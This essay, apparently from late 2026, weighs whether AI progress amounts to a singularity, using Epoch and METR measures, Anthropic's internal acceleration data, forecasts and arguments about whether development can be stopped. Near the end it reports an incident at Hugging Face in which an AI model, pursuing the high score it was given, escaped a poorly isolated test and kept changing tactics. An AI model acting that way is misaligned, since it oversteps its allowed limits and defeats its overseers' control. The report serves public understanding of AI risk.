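| Discontinuity | A measure gains many years' worth of its old progress in a short time | A somewhat steeper trend |
| Unpredictability | Forecasters with good records become much worse at predicting equally far ahead | One surprising discovery |
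| Irreversibility | People with the power to stop or reverse the change make a serious attempt and fail | Nobody has tried |

Release dates show why the third column matters. Claude Opus 4 came out 444 days after Claude 3 Opus, according to Forbes data that Shivam cites, but Anthropic's next two leading models followed at gaps of 186 and 73 days. In 2026 the average gap fell to about 60 days. But companies decide what counts as a new model, and releasing two small upgrades instead of one large one shortens the average gap.

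### Is AI progress speeding up?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of AI capability and tested how well each curve predicted results that had not been used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The paper attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

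The best score on Epoch's Capabilities Index rose by roughly 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 per cent faster than before. A later estimate, with data up to September 2026, was 14 points a year. So progress in released models sped up once and then stayed roughly steady. But the index has no natural unit, so steady gains on it could still reflect exponential growth in some underlying ability.

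METR's "time horizon" uses a unit that is easier to understand, the time a human expert would need to complete a task. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at least half the time. This rose from about four minutes for Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 to roughly twelve hours by early 2026, which is about seven and a half doublings in two years, or roughly one every three months.

The models then became too good for METR's present tasks, with which it considers results above 16 hours unreliable. Longer tasks are expensive to prepare because someone has to find out how long people take to do them. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought a horizon of 100 hours plausible by the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. If three people each attempted 50 tasks of that length, they would need a total of 15,000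 hours, or more than seven years of full-time work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also describe these capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

#### Inside Anthropic

The most direct evidence of a recent acceleration comes from one company. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October 2026, interviewed employees and studied internal data, including scores for unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

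The main measurement was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

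The result is less certain than its confidence interval implies. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the method of analysis, and only 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. The index also favours tasks that are easy to check, and progress may have been unusually slow in the years METR used for comparison.

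Outsiders cannot check the most important evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepts that this makes the work harder to check but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster.

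In September, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work, and the percentages came from ratings by Anthropic's own models. Yet the company had not found a sustained doubling in its rate of progress. Both can be true because AI could lead much of the work without speeding up the steps that limit overall progress. METR thought that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

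In informal polls, employees using the best internal model gave a much higher average figure, about 12 times their usual productivity. METR considered this very weak evidence. In a review of an earlier risk report, METR (2026) had also criticized the sample size and framing of a survey of how Anthropic's staff used its models. Even a real twelvefold gain might speed up the company as a whole by much less. If AI made 55 per cent of a project twelve times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole project would go only about twice as fast.

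#### Tests of AI as a researcher

Anthropic's other figures are impressive but narrow. The company says Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code added to its products. On one internal test, Claude Mythos Preview made a training program run about 52 times as fast, while a skilled human made it run about four times as fast. In a safety research experiment, Claude agents closed 97 per cent of a performance gap, while two researchers closed 23 per cent in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Anthropic concluded that models still lag in choosing their own goals, and that recursive self-improvement "is not inevitable".

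Whether progress is accelerating can depend on which result one measures. Exame's *IA pode começar a melhorar a si mesma antes do esperado* (2026) describes TasteVal, a test in which 20 models proposed experiments for eight problems in AI development. The same coding agent ran all the experiments, and the researchers compared the results with the best attempts by 24 human experts. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the experts using less than half the computing power.

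By this measure, the leading models had doubled in efficiency every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. But the researchers found no similar acceleration in the quality of the final results, which they estimated doubled every 14.6 months. The models also did not have to decide which problems were worth studying or train a successor.

#### The wider economy

There is less evidence of acceleration outside AI research. Most executives in the survey that Cunningham and colleagues cited had seen no effect on productivity or employment. ABC News mentions thousands of recent job cuts that employers attribute to AI. But Marcus points out that some companies boast of replacing staff and then quietly rehire people, so payroll records are better evidence than announcements.

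Clark discussed an extreme scenario that economists could check, in which US output grows from $30.77 trillion to about $44 trillion by 2030. That would require growth of about 9 per cent a year for four years. If those figures are adjusted for inflation, growth would be at least three times the usual US rate in recent decades, and the national accounts would show it.

### Has there been a break?

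If Anthropic made two years' progress in one, it is about a year ahead of its old trend. That matters a lot to its competitors, but it is small compared with even a five-year jump, and tiny compared with the hundred-year jumps that AI Impacts counted as large.

An apparent break in a trend may also be a change in its slope. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered in May 2026 whether Mythos was a leap forward, especially on tasks that require a model to act independently. He thought it was too early to tell, because Mythos was a single data point and its results might have come from an unusually large increase in computing power. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks later evidence points to a lasting acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he argues that the public models could still fit a single jump at Mythos with no other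 change, but that the unreleased models do not.

No company has clearly pulled ahead of the others, either. Zvi reports in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the Epoch index in mid-November. This comparison excludes unreleased models, where a lead would appear first.

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be a landmark if mathematicians confirm it, but there is no trend for such problems that would show how many years early it came. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, argues that AI should soon be able to automate AI research because it demands much less intellect than the Riemann hypothesis. But he also names "experimentation" among the remaining gaps. A mathematician can check a proof without building anything, whereas an AI researcher may have to train a model to test an idea, so even an AI that is brilliant at mathematics could have to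 wait for results.

### Are forecasts failing?

Some well-informed people underestimated the acceleration. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial one, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. But Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times about six weeks before METR's report. These forecasts differ in degree, and Anthropic's later one was closer. If the future had become unknowable in Vinge's strong sense, informed forecasters would do no better than anyone else.

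People who say the singularity has begun are still making forecasts. Altman expects it to be "hugely positive", and Clark has given probabilities. The main current forecasts concern quite different events. The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* reports those from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

| Source of forecast | Date or probability | Event |
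|---|---|---|
| Clark, May 2026 | 30% by 2027, about 60% by the end of 2028 | An AI trains a more powerful successor with no human involved |
| Clark, October 2026 | 2027 most likely | Recursive self-improvement becomes possible |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | By 2027 | A superhuman AI researcher |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028 | AI that can automate all white-collar work |
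| OpenAI | March 2028, as a target | An AI researcher that can advance deep learning and safety research |
| Some experts in a 2025 review of over 8,000 predictions | About 50% within a few decades | Human-level AI |

None of these is a forecast of the singularity itself. An AI might train its successor long before it could do every office job, so Clark's dates are consistent with the much later ones for human-level AI. An AI that could automate all white-collar work might still take years to do so, because companies would have to install it and customers would have to trust it.

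The early forecasts are not independent either. The AI Futures Project moved its dates forward by five months and cited METR's findings as its biggest new piece of evidence. Any other forecaster who used those findings relied on the same partly redacted report. Clark also has a financial interest in confidence about AI, since Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, though that does not make his forecast wrong.

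Vinge's forecast is also still open. It will have failed if superhuman intelligence has not appeared by the end of 2030. The forecasts for 2027 and 2028 fall before that deadline but concern narrower events.

### Can people still turn back?

In Shivam's account of the Business Insider interviews, James Barrat, an author who has long warned about AI, was the only expert who agreed with Altman. He cited the attack on Hugging Face as evidence that AI had "slipped from our control". Investigators at Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions over several days and found that the attackers changed tactics whenever they met an obstacle.

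This was a serious but temporary loss of control. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, notes that the model never stopped pursuing the high score it had been told to achieve. Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist also at Cambridge, blames the test's poor isolation, which engineers know how to improve.

The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026 are more relevant because both companies chose to stop some training and succeeded. Marcus thinks people could still shut AI down but don't, mainly "because of greed". Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, sees a coordination problem in which "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". He was one of more than 1,100 researchers who asked governments to prepare ways to slow AI development if necessary. Wang also insists that the path to superintelligence "is not inevitable".

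If Marcus or Gao is right, AI development continues because people choose to continue it, and they could choose differently. This is evidence against the claim that the world has passed a point of no return, but it does not show that stopping would be easy. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down while METR was finding that his company had roughly doubled its pace.

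Organizations could also measure how dependent they are becoming on AI. A hospital or bank could switch off these systems for a day each year, with safeguards for urgent work, and record how long its staff took to restore normal service. If they needed an hour in 2027 but three weeks in 2030, going back would have become much harder, even if nobody had noticed a change from month to month.
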